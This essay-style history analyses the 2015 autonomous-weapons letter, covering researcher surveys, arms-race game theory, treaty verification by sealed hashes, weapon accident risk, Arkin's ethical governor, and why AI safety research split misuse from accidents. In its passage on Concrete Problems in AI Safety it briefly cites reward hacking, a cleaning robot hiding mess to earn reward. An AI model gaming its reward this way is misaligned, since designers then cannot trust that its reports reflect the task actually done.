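A survey conducted four years later provided better evidence. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues wrote to 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the survey in September and October 2019. Each respondent was asked about two of three military uses of AI, so only about two thirds gave a view on lethal autonomous weapons. They rated how much they supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on each use, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

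| Military use | Average answer | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
| Logistics | 0.5 | 6% |

This supports the letter fairly strongly, because a majority strongly objected to other people working on such weapons, which goes further than having no interest in building them. 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation took up such work, and 25% said they would speak out in the media or online.

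Academics were more likely to respond to the survey, and the sample probably under-represents researchers in industry. The respondents also answered after four years of campaigning, and a year after some 3,000 Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon computer-vision project, so their answers may not reflect opinion in 2015. A weapons programme also needs only a few hundred competent AI researchers, and the same figures suggest that it could find them.

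Researchers did not object to military work in general. When Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed 160 AI professionals in US industry about projects funded by the Defense Department, 38% viewed such work positively, 39% were neutral and 24% viewed it negatively. Zhang and colleagues note that these professionals, too, were more opposed to battlefield uses than to others. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* later compared this survey with a second and found in both that most people in the technology sector were willing to work on defence projects, depending on the end use.

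Two other results from Zhang and colleagues help explain why a treaty appealed to this group. On a scale from 0 to 3, respondents working in the United States rated their trust in the US military at 0.73 and in the United Nations at 1.74. The American public rated its trust in the military at 1.56 and in the United Nations at 1.06.

Also, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. The questionnaire described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and "better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". Like the wording of the January letter, this description fits accidents better than misuse.

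The second half of the premise, about a backlash, is harder to test. Russell told NPR that people would find robots that track and kill humans "repulsive" and might turn against AI research as a whole. The campaign also risked contributing to a backlash, since much of the online coverage of the letter used pictures from the *Terminator* films.

### When two states would hold back

Most of the letter's argument is about an arms race. Whether a treaty could prevent one depends on what each state gains by being the only one to build the weapons. In this example, which uses invented numbers, two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to build autonomous weapons or refrain. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

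| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states prefer a world where neither has the weapons (3 each) to one where both do (1 each). Goose writes that governments came to see blinding lasers this way before banning them. But if B refrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining, and if B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. So A builds no matter what B does, B reasons the same way, and both end up with 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A treaty that is only a promise does not help, because each side gains by breaking it.

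Now suppose that being the only builder is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the weapons add little to what the army already has, or because other countries would shun the builder. Mutual restraint is then stable, since a state that breaks it drops from 3 to 2. A race is also stable, because a state that stops alone drops from 1 to 0. Which one happens depends on trust. If A believes B will refrain with probability p, refraining is worth 3p to A and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so A does better by refraining only if p is above one half.

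The letter's premise that one state building the weapons starts a race holds in both versions, because a state whose rival builds always does better by building too. The premise would fail if states had a good way to counter the weapons without building their own. For example, if jammers and nets raised the payoff of refraining alone from 0 to 1.5, A would not build even if B did.

Verification can make a treaty hold even in the first version. Suppose inspectors detect secret building with probability d, early enough for the other state to catch up, so that the cheating state gets 1 instead of 4. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − d) + d = 4 − 3d on average, while keeping the treaty is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice once d is above one third. If sole possession were worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch more than about 78% of violations.

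The more decisive the weapons are, the more reliable inspections must be, though they need not be perfect. This is awkward for supporters of a ban, because the more they stress the power the weapons would give their owner, the more tempting cheating looks. The Korean sentry robot suggests that cheating might also be hard to catch, since an inspector would see the same gun whether or not someone planned to switch it to autonomous mode in a war. Inspectors must also avoid false alarms, because a state that wrongly believes its rival is building the weapons will want to build them too.

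The letter's precedents look less alike on this point. Blinding lasers probably gave little advantage to a state that alone had them, so a ban could hold without much inspection. The ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme despite signing it.

### The objections and the replies

Evan Ackerman, a writer and editor at *IEEE Spectrum*, published the first widely read objection the week the letter came out. He thought a ban would be futile because the technology was cheap and useful. In a passage quoted in Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots*, he argued that companies will keep giving quadcopters more range, autonomy and payload because everybody wants delivery drones, and that armies want the same improvements.

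Jerry Kaplan, who taught the ethics of AI at Stanford, made the same point in the *New York Times*. In *Robot Weapons*, Kaplan (2015) used the letter's third premise to oppose its conclusion, arguing that if the weapons need no great expertise or expense, adversaries with other ethical standards may get them despite the treaty.

This seems right about small attacks. Terrorists don't sign treaties, and a group could convert a dozen delivery drones into weapons without an arms factory. But the worst cases in the letter, such as killing an entire ethnic group, would take many thousands of working weapons, and a treaty that stopped states from mass-producing them would make such attacks much harder.

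Ackerman's other main argument was that robots might fight better than people. He said a robot can check whether someone has a weapon, is pointing it and has fired it, and can then apply the rules of engagement. In an extract in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, he compared this with self-driving cars, saying that you should let a car drive if it is even 5% more likely to keep you safe than your own driving. He asked whether we aren't likewise obliged to develop armed robots if they could reduce casualties.

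The *Vice* writer, who otherwise sympathised with Ackerman, noticed that software able to spare civilians is useful only if the people who program and command it care about sparing them, which is a weak point in his argument. Carmakers want their passengers to arrive alive, but a warlord's victims cannot count on similar concern. Ackerman did address bad intentions, arguing that the blame lies with the people who decide to use a technology and not with the technology. That establishes who is guilty but not that a ban would be useless, since states also restrict nerve gas, which does nothing until somebody releases it.

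Russell, Tegmark and Walsh answered Ackerman jointly. Walsh also replied on his own to Jai Galliott, a researcher on military robots who had once supported ICRAC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, Galliott (2015) called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless" and argued, among other things, that navies already had such weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles. Walsh answered in The Conversation, in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, that the Phalanx is defensive and that the signatories wanted to ban only offensive weapons. He added that weapons can be banned even if they already exist, as anti-personnel mines were, and that states have since destroyed 46 million of those mines.

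The reply about mines is good, but the line between offensive and defensive weapons is less clear than Walsh suggests. He cites the Korean sentry robot, which guards a border, to show that robots can kill without human intervention. If guarding is defensive, the ban he supports does not cover his own example. Kaplan assumed that the ban would cover a land mine with a camera, though armies mostly lay mines to defend ground.

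Walsh had a stronger argument when he complained that Galliott never described where an arms race would end. But Walsh was wrong, or at least very generous, to list the US Department of Defense among the supporters of a ban "for the time being". Its 2012 directive regulated the weapons without prohibiting them, and Goose reports that at the April 2015 meeting only the United States and Israel explicitly kept open the option of acquiring them.

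Other critics doubted that anyone could say what the ban would cover. Moshe Vardi, the editor of *Communications of the ACM*, argued in *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that "autonomous" is a hopelessly vague word. He noted that the robot assassin in *The Terminator* would not count as autonomous, because a computer network chose its victim. Horowitz, in a later essay, also found the concept extremely broad and divided it into munitions, platforms and operational systems. A rule written for a homing missile would hardly suit a computer that plans a campaign, even though both may choose targets.

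Kaplan used the example of a land mine to argue that the letter's comparison with chemical and biological weapons fails. Nobody can control gas or germs after their release, whereas an AI weapon could spare non-combatants, stay inside a set area or stop on command. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, but one with a cheap camera and some software could tell a child from an adult or look for a uniform. Kaplan preferred international standards, compulsory testing and controls after deployment.

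Wallach, an FLI grantee, replied to Kaplan in *Ensuring Human Control Over Military Robotics* (2015), pointing out that most mines are buried, so dirt would cover the camera. His better argument was that critics were picking single situations in which a machine does well and ignoring the weapons' effect on war in general. He argued that one war started by a robot by accident, or by a leader because none of his own soldiers would die, would cancel out all the lives saved. That could easily be true of a large war, but Wallach didn't estimate how likely one was. He also acknowledged more openly than the letter did that the weapons had clear benefits, that terms would be hard to agree on, and that there would be "no foolproof inspection regimes".

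The most developed case against a ban came from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who had worked for years on making military robots obey the laws of war. He debated Goose in December 2015 in Communications of the ACM's *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*. Arkin began with human soldiers, who kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion, and he saw little hope of changing that. He argued that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure. It also need not fit new information to what it already expects, a mistake that contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

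He did not claim that such robots existed or would exist soon. In *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he lists unsolved problems, such as recognising people who are wounded or surrendering. He would have limited the robots to narrow tasks, like clearing rooms or countering snipers, in wars between states and with few civilians nearby. They would have worked alongside human soldiers who could override them.

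Arkin's case is mostly about what a careful army might do with the weapons, while the letter is mostly about what a careless or murderous owner would do, so both could be right. Goose connects the two by arguing that an army with weapons approved for one narrow use will be tempted to use them elsewhere in the heat of battle, and that once the weapons are legitimate, states will mass-produce them and they will spread. Vardi doubted both men. He was pessimistic about banning technology from war, but he also expected military designers to keep working mainly on making weapons more lethal, with the protection of civilians "a minor goal at best".

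Arkin and Goose disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Arkin supported a moratorium on developing and deploying the weapons until someone could show that they would save civilians, and said he would accept a ban if they could not. The two men differed over research. Goose would have allowed general work on robotics and AI but prohibited any explicitly intended for fully autonomous weapons, while Arkin thought this prohibited work was needed to find out whether the weapons could be humane.

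## 2013–2016: research on control, accidents and treaty verification

Arkin had been doing such research since 2006 with US Army funding, and had built a software prototype. Others were working out how inspectors could check that states kept to a ban, and how autonomous weapons would fail in practice. This work bears on several of the questions raised in January, and some of it is quite technical. But it came from physicists, defence analysts and roboticists, and FLI's grants paid for none of it.

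### Checking compliance with a ban

A ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be fairly easy to verify, because an inspector can see whether a vehicle has room for people. A ban on autonomous weapons that still allows remotely controlled ones, as the July letter proposed, is much harder to verify. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that converting one into the other could be as simple as flipping a switch in the software. They considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no such option, and expected states to find the attempt far too intrusive.

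Mark Gubrud worked in Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, and Jürgen Altmann, the ICRAC co-founder, in experimental physics at Dortmund. They proposed to check individual attacks afterwards:

1. An operator selects a target at a console and gives the command to attack. The console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
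2. A sealed device on the console computes a short code, called a hash, from this record and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because everyone may know how it works.
3. A second glass box, on the weapon, receives the hash and notes when the weapon fired. The command has to come before the shot.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically and collect the hashes. The state keeps the records.
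5. If someone has good reason to suspect that a weapon attacked on its own, the state produces the record of that attack, and the inspectors check it against the hash.

A hash function always turns the same record into the same code. A toy version treats the record as a number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose operator 4 selects target 27 at 14:02. The record becomes 4271402, and the glass box stores the remainder, 7. The weapon then destroys target 31, a bus. The government changes 27 to 31 in its record to make it look as if a person chose the bus. But the new number, 4311402, leaves a remainder of 43, so the inspectors know that someone has altered the record, even though they never had a copy of it.

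The toy version is easy to cheat. If the government also changes the time to 16:57, the number becomes 4311657 and the remainder is 7 again, though the glass box's own time stamp would then reveal the change. Cheating is much harder with a real hash function such as SHA-256, a common one with about 10^77 possible codes. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same SHA-256 code.

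Gubrud and Altmann add that a spy who stole the inspectors' database would find only "strings of gibberish". This is true if the records are hard to guess. A spy could guess the toy record by trying every combination of operator, target and minute until the code matched, but no one could do this with several seconds of video.

A matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the glass box sealed it. It does not reveal an attack by a weapon without a glass box. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register all their remotely operated weapons, but inspectors would need another way to find unregistered ones. The hash also cannot stop a state from installing new software when a war begins and inspectors are no longer welcome. The gap in the records might be discovered later, but the state would already have been able to use the weapons.

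A genuine record can still show very little human control if the operator merely pressed a button when the computer prompted them, as in Roff and Moyes's later example. Gubrud and Altmann tried to exclude this with a strict rule that the commander must hold fire unless they have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. The record could show whether this information was on the screen, but not whether anyone thought about it.

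In the earlier example of two rival states, a treaty held only if inspectors were likely enough to detect cheating in time. Hashes hardly raise that chance, since they help only after an attack. Early warning would have to come from on-site inspections and intelligence services. The two physicists argued persuasively that an army must test autonomous weapons extensively in autonomous mode to make them effective, and that such tests are hard to hide.

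They called their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and at "nonstrategic military targets", but expected that other weapons, such as swarms that attack major weapon systems, might need stronger measures. The armed quadcopter belongs to the first group. Gubrud and Altmann's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* is less careful. It concludes that no state would risk cheating for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits", although their own working paper describes the potential military importance of some of these weapons as high.

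The proposal was an answer to the question of whether states could enforce a ban, which FLI published some 20 months later, in January 2015. The working paper does not name a funder. ICRAC's announcement, *ICRAC Working Paper Series launched* (Sauer, 2013), presented the technical part as "a first conceptual sketch". An obvious next step would have been to build a glass box and let other engineers try to cheat it.

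### Verification research in 2025 and 2026

Limits on software are still difficult to verify. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare military AI with nuclear missiles. Inspectors under a 1980s treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers are developing methods to work out how neural networks compute their answers, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

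Both work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, and they were addressing a machine-learning conference, whose members they want to lead this research. They concede that the time for AI arms control "may not be now", and point to confidence-building measures as an alternative, such as openness between governments about their military AI research. Their subject is wider than Gubrud and Altmann's because it includes language models that advise commanders. Sealed attack records would work less well for these models, because the record of a command shows that a general gave it but not how much a model's advice influenced the decision.

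A newer kind of cryptographic proof may eventually fill one of the gaps that hashes leave. It could let a state show that a particular declared model produced an output, without revealing the model. Such proofs are slow to produce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a time of 803 seconds to prove a single inference by Llama-13B, a mid-sized language model, on a data-centre chip. Inspectors looking into an old attack could wait that long, and the software in a small weapon might be simpler. But a proof about the declared model would not rule out a second, undeclared one.

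*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is about rules for large-scale AI, not weapons, and much of the research it builds on concerns the control of computing power. Such control makes sense for AI that needs a large data centre, but it is less useful against a quadcopter whose software runs on a small chip. The paper also notes that members of the chemical weapons treaty may demand an inspection of a suspected cheat, but that no such inspection had taken place by 2021. This is discouraging for Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, which also depends on somebody asking to see the record.

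States would also have to agree on what they were limiting. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) suggests stricter oversight for any system that meets two conditions. The system must need machine learning to function, in a way that creates risks such as misidentified targets or worse performance in unfamiliar places, and it must contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if only by giving advice. Software that recommends targets to an officer would be covered, but the Harpy would be exempt because its behaviour is simple and predictable.

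This is clearer than most definitions of autonomy, and it avoids the argument about whether a person is in the loop. But it identifies weapons mainly by how they might fail, so it is better suited to safety rules than to a ban intended to prevent massacres. The researchers, from Harvard and the US Army War College, also complained that technical experts were still underrepresented in discussions about regulation.

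### Accidents

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) put law and ethics aside. He assumed that an autonomous weapon would behave lawfully under most conditions and asked what would happen when it failed. The MacArthur Foundation paid for the report. Scharre had helped write US policy on autonomous weapons at the Pentagon, according to Gizmodo's *Autonomous Killing Machines Are More Dangerous Than We Think*.

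His main idea came from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of "normal accidents" concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that serious accidents in such a system may be rare but will happen eventually, however careful the staff are.

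His classic case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal shut down two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Another valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. The operators took more than two hours to find the second valve. Each fault was small, but the operators had no way of knowing how the faults were interacting.

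Scharre's military examples are two accidents with the Patriot, an American air-defence system, during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 24 March, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile. The radio system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly failed. The operator still had to approve the shot and did so, killing the Tornado's crew. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, described the operators' attitude as an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation".

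After that the army kept its Patriots on standby. On 2 April a battery falsely detected an incoming missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the system to "ready" to prepare for it. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired at once. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why the missile homed in on that aircraft.

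These were two of only 11 Patriot engagements in the war, but the error rate was tiny relative to the number of chances for a mistake, since 60 batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Scharre uses this to warn that a low failure rate can still mean many accidents. A weapon that attacks a friendly aircraft in one encounter out of 10,000 will attack about 200 in two million encounters.

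The second Patriot case fits Perrow's theory well, but the first is weaker evidence that accidents are inevitable. It involved a fault that the army already knew about from training exercises and had not fixed, and Scharre accepts that better design and training could have prevented part of what went wrong. *Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces accidents of this sort to the way armed forces buy software, because users who first see a system in final testing see it too late to change its basic design. If that is right, involving soldiers earlier could prevent many of these accidents.

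Better purchasing would help less with Scharre's other main worry, that a whole fleet might fail at once. If 1,000 soldiers each have a one in 1,000 chance of misjudging a certain kind of situation, on average one of them will get it wrong. If they judge independently, the chance that ten or more do is about one in ten million. A fleet of 1,000 identical weapons whose software fails in one situation out of 1,000 would also average one failure, but if they all met the same situation, either none or all 1,000 would fail. A test of 100 randomly chosen situations would miss the fault about 90% of the time.

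Something similar happened to eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment. When they crossed the international date line, all their onboard computers shut down. Testers had not found the fault, although the date line's location was well known.

Scharre wanted a person to approve each attack mainly because this would limit the damage from an accident. The Patriot operators did not prevent either accident, but people could stop the batteries before the mistake repeated itself many times. An autonomous aircraft out of radio contact might go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. The argument is plausible, but no army had yet had such an accident, which Scharre called "mass fratricide". He wanted armed forces to weigh the risk against the military value, which he thought was doubtful for weapons that hunt people, but he did not call for a ban.

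Scharre addressed January's question about accidental wars. He thought autonomous weapons might start them, and compared the danger to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to push American share prices down by nearly 10% within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading during a crash, but nobody can halt two armies whose machines react to each other faster than their commanders can follow. The comparison shows how such a war could begin, but not how likely it is.

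Scharre was closer to the safety community than Gubrud and Altmann were. He cites Russell's 2015 Geneva talk on image recognition and refers readers to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the dangers of more general AI. He and Roff took part in an April 2016 expert meeting that contributed to *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Scharre also describes an experiment in which neural networks classified images that looked like static as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Dietterich's FLI project on unforeseen situations dealt with a similar weakness, but the weapons researchers and the safety community worked on the problem separately.

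### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin wanted to program weapons to obey the law. Communications of the ACM reports that he proposed the project to the Army Research Office in 2006 and received three years of funding. The resulting system included an "ethical governor", a program that allows or blocks each attack proposed by the weapon's main software. He named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

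The governor first turns the data from sensors and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is an enemy convoy" or "the target is near a hospital". It compares these with a list of prohibitions, some from the laws of war and some from the orders for that mission. If the attack would break any of them, the governor blocks it. If not, the governor checks whether the orders require force against this kind of target, and blocks the attack if they do not.

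An attack that gets this far must also be proportionate. The governor estimates the harm to civilians and buildings from different ways of carrying out the attack and searches for the least harmful. Each target has a military necessity rating from 1 to 5, and the governor then looks up the most collateral damage allowed at that rating in a table, from none at 1 to "high" at 5.

Arkin and his colleagues tested this in a simulator. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The cemetery counted as cultural property, so the governor blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor selected an attack that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

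All of this depends on the statements being true. Arkin openly assumed that future sensors would identify targets accurately and report how certain they were. If the software classifies a child's toy as a rifle with high confidence, every check will treat the child as a combatant. The governor can prevent an attack that would be unlawful given the information it has, but it cannot independently check that information.

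The more basic objection is that a program cannot judge proportionality, because expected civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. The advantage of destroying a convoy also depends on the rest of the war, and may be large in the morning but close to nothing by the afternoon if the enemy has begun to negotiate. Lawyers were actively debating the question. At an expert meeting of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Arkin spoke on ethical restraint and Marco Sassòli on whether autonomous weapons could respect proportionality.

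Whoever fills in the table and rates the targets makes this judgement before Arkin's program runs, and the values in the prototype were invented for the demonstration. A defender could reply that armed forces already give their officers rules about acceptable damage, and that a machine would follow them more consistently than a frightened lieutenant. This is a fair reply for a short attack on a known target, but it gets weaker as the mission gets longer, because the rating goes out of date, which an officer might notice but the governor would not detect. Roff's objection to weapons that go from one attack to the next without checking back also applies here.

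Arkin had also addressed January's question about keeping particular people responsible. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) describe a "responsibility advisor", a companion program for weapons with a governor, and discuss what happens when an operator overrides the system.

He was still presenting the approach to the defence industry in 2014, and DARPA has funded a recent version. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes running a weapon through many simulated variants of a mission, including the convoy by the hospital, and giving it a score. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers and added letters mean that it does better than the law requires. Because a person sets the legal standard, the proposal partly answers the objection about proportionality.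 Two of the four researchers work for Lockheed Martin, an arms manufacturer, and the paper reports no test results.

Arkin had little connection with the safety community. He presented part of the design at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis in 2008, but he worked in robotics, with funding from the armed forces. Still, his problem resembled one that safety researchers had taken on: how to make a machine respect limits while it pursues a goal.

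Arkin's design addressed accidents and unlawful orders from lower in the chain of command, but not misuse by the weapon's owner. Two people with separate authorisation have to agree before anyone can change the prohibitions taken from the laws of war. That would stop a rogue operator, but a government that controls both people could delete the prohibition on attacking hospitals.

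## 2015–2016: why misuse went to policy and accidents to technical research

Some people in the safety community worried that the owners of AI systems would misuse them. In August 2015, a month after the letter on autonomous weapons, Open Philanthropy called misuse potentially as important as losing control of AI. By mid-2016, however, safety researchers had a detailed technical agenda for accidents and nothing comparable for misuse.

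### The division in the documents

The judgement comes from *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short review that Open Philanthropy's staff wrote to help decide how to prioritise the subject. The review described two dangers. One was that a very capable system would pursue a badly specified goal and nobody could stop it. The other was that governments or other groups would misuse AI for surveillance, for cyberattacks, or to plan and run a country's military operations. The review added that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, the most active organisations in the field, had not made misuse a major focus.

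The passage is based on a conversation with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu, who approved the wording. He suggested that automated military strategy might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI, and one of the hardest to address. The fear was that a country that expected a rival to automate its strategy might act first, which could upset nuclear deterrence. The review expressly separates this concern from autonomous weapons such as armed quadcopters.

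Open Philanthropy then listed research areas that its advisers Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt had highlighted, such as teaching systems human values and making them robust to changes of context. All were meant to reduce unintended consequences. For misuse, the staff only noted that they should later look into what anyone could do about it, "especially in terms of policy research or advocacy". So they expected the answer to lie in policy before they had investigated it.

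Holden Karnofsky, who led this work, set out the division more fully in May 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post with the same main title as the review. The post is about "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He described misuse risk as the risk that such AI gives enormous power to authoritarians, terrorists or other people who seek it, and accident risk as the risk that a capable system pursues its assigned goal in harmful ways that nobody expected.

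He thought there were "important technical challenges" to work on for accidents. For misuse, he wanted institutions with policy expertise to consider how governments, companies and researchers should react in different scenarios, and he suggested starting with the misuse of surveillance and drones. He was also less sure about misuse, writing that he "preliminarily" felt there was useful work to do on it.

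Amodei had by then moved to Google, where he helped write the technical agenda. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, limited themselves to accidents, by which they meant "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from designing an AI system badly. They described five problems, using the example of a robot that cleans offices:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because the vase is in its way.
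- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- Oversight: it cannot ask the staff about every object, so it throws away something valuable.
- Exploration: it tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it learned its job in a factory and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" focuses on accidents, in which a system causes harm its designer did not want. Misuse comes up near the end, in a list of related problems, where the entry on "Abuse" is a single question about how to prevent people from using machine learning to attack or harm others. That entry cites only the July 2015 letter, while the entries on fairness and security cite six works each.

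In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues distinguished abuse from security. Fooling someone else's face-recognition system is a security problem, while training a "smart hacker" program to break into websites is abuse. They wrote that research on all the listed topics was urgent and promising, but for abuse they pointed readers to a petition.

MIRI's agenda was narrower still. Its stated mission was "foundational mathematical research" to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact. Russell and colleagues drew on several of its papers for the long-term half of their research priorities. One is about a system that rewrites its own program and needs to be confident that the new version will reason correctly. Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out the obvious way to prove this. Others are about how a machine should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about, or when it has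 not yet worked out everything that follows from its beliefs. These problems arise no matter who owns the machine or what they want it for.

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, by then in charge of Open Philanthropy's work on AI, gave a talk in which he used somewhat different terms. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, spoke of "misalignment" where Karnofsky had mostly spoken of accidents, and put misuse under "strategic risks", together with arms races. (Some later writers keep all three words. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an accident is an unintended failure, while a misaligned system knowingly acts against its developer's intent.)

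Dewey acknowledged that the two halves were uneven. Machine learning already had people with the skills for research on misalignment, so Open Philanthropy could fund professors and their students. Research on strategic risks had no natural academic home, and he said "we're not really sure how to build this field". He mentioned autonomous weapons once, in reply to a question about jobs, as something that might make governments react dramatically to AI.

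The documents offer some reasons for this division, and readers can infer others.

| Possible reason | Did anyone give it at the time? |
|---|---|
| Misuse involves no malfunction | Inferred from the definitions |
| A campaign and a UN forum already existed | Mostly inferred, though Walsh said the letter was meant to help the UN talks |
| Chemists and biologists offered a model | Stated in the Future of Life Institute letter of July 2015 |
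| Researchers feared a backlash | Stated in the same letter, and in another form by Karnofsky |
| Technical work might improve weapons | Inferred |
| Research on accidents was more tractable | Stated by Karnofsky, Dewey and Amodei |
| Advanced AI mattered more than present weapons | Stated by Karnofsky |

### When the requirement is the harm

The first reason is the most fundamental. In the research-priorities document's terms, engineers prove that a system will satisfy requirements ψ as long as assumptions φ hold. The robot vacuum cleaner that keeps dumping its dirt satisfies its ψ. When the owner complains, the designer changes ψ to require a clean floor.

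Suppose a warlord writes a requirement, ψ, that every man between 12 and 60 in a district be dead by dawn. The assumptions, φ, cover the weather, the satellite signal and the number of quadcopters. His engineers prove that if φ is true, the men will die. If they improve the proof so that it no longer assumes dry weather, it guarantees that the men will die in the rain as well. The warlord has no fault to report, because the system does what he specified.

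The warlord's requirement is mathematically no different in kind from the vacuum cleaner's. Russell and colleagues point out that nobody can verify a specification, because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" to check it against. Research on how machines can learn what people want does not help, since a machine that studied the warlord would learn ψ correctly. OpenAI's *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, a post announcing the June 2016 paper, equates preventing accidents with "ensuring that AI systems do what people actually want them to do", and those people include the warlord.

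This is a good argument that research on accidents will not prevent misuse, but technical research might still help. In the argument, the warlord writes the whole requirement. Someone else could add a second requirement, κ, that the weapon fires only after a person has approved that particular target. Engineers can try to prove that the weapon satisfies κ whatever its owner orders, and to build it so that he cannot remove κ without leaving traces. Arkin's rule that two people must agree to a change, and the glass boxes that Gubrud and Altmann proposed, were attempts at parts of this.

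A warlord whose men approve every target would still satisfy κ, but he would need a lot of men, and some of them might refuse. Whether he has to accept κ is a political question, while whether it works and whether a foreign inspector can check it are largely engineering questions.

The argument also applies only partly to MIRI's long-term aim of creating AI whose goals are good for people in general. Such a system, if anyone could build one, would refuse the warlord's order, but he would presumably buy a different one.

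The definitions of 2016 fit this reasoning well, though Amodei, Karnofsky and Dewey do not seem to have given it as their reason for leaving misuse to policy experts. The reasoning also does not explain why safety researchers in practice left out weapons in general as well as misuse. If they stayed away from weapons because misuse involves no malfunction, they should have been interested in weapons that do malfunction. When a quadcopter mistakes a child's toy for a rifle, for example, the error may well be due to distributional shift, if its training pictures contained few toys. Yet none of FLI's grants was for research on making weapons less prone to such errors, and Amodei and colleagues chose a cleaning robot as their running example. It was Scharre, a defence analyst, who studied how autonomous weapons fail.

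### The forum, the chemists and the backlash

The campaign and the forum explain the letter much better than they explain the lack of research. Communications of the ACM (2015) reported that the letter followed the CCW meeting of April 2015, and quoted Walsh as saying it was meant to "help move the UN talks along". Without those talks, AI researchers might have written a different sort of letter or none.

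But if the forum had drawn people away from research, one would expect more research on types of misuse that had no forum. Automated military strategy had no comparable campaign or treaty talks, and Amodei had called it understudied, yet the agenda he published a year later was about accidents. The forum also created some demand for research, since the Red Cross wanted more data on existing weapons and Roff's dataset provided it.

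In making their case to the public, the signatories compared AI researchers to chemists and biologists. The comparison suggests that scientists should refuse to build the weapons and support a treaty, and many AI researchers did roughly that. But chemists also developed methods for detecting traces of nerve agents, which inspectors use to check compliance with the chemical weapons treaty, and seismologists worked out how to tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Russell knew arms-control verification well from his work on the test-ban treaty. If AI researchers had followed these examples closely, some would have worked on how to inspect software.

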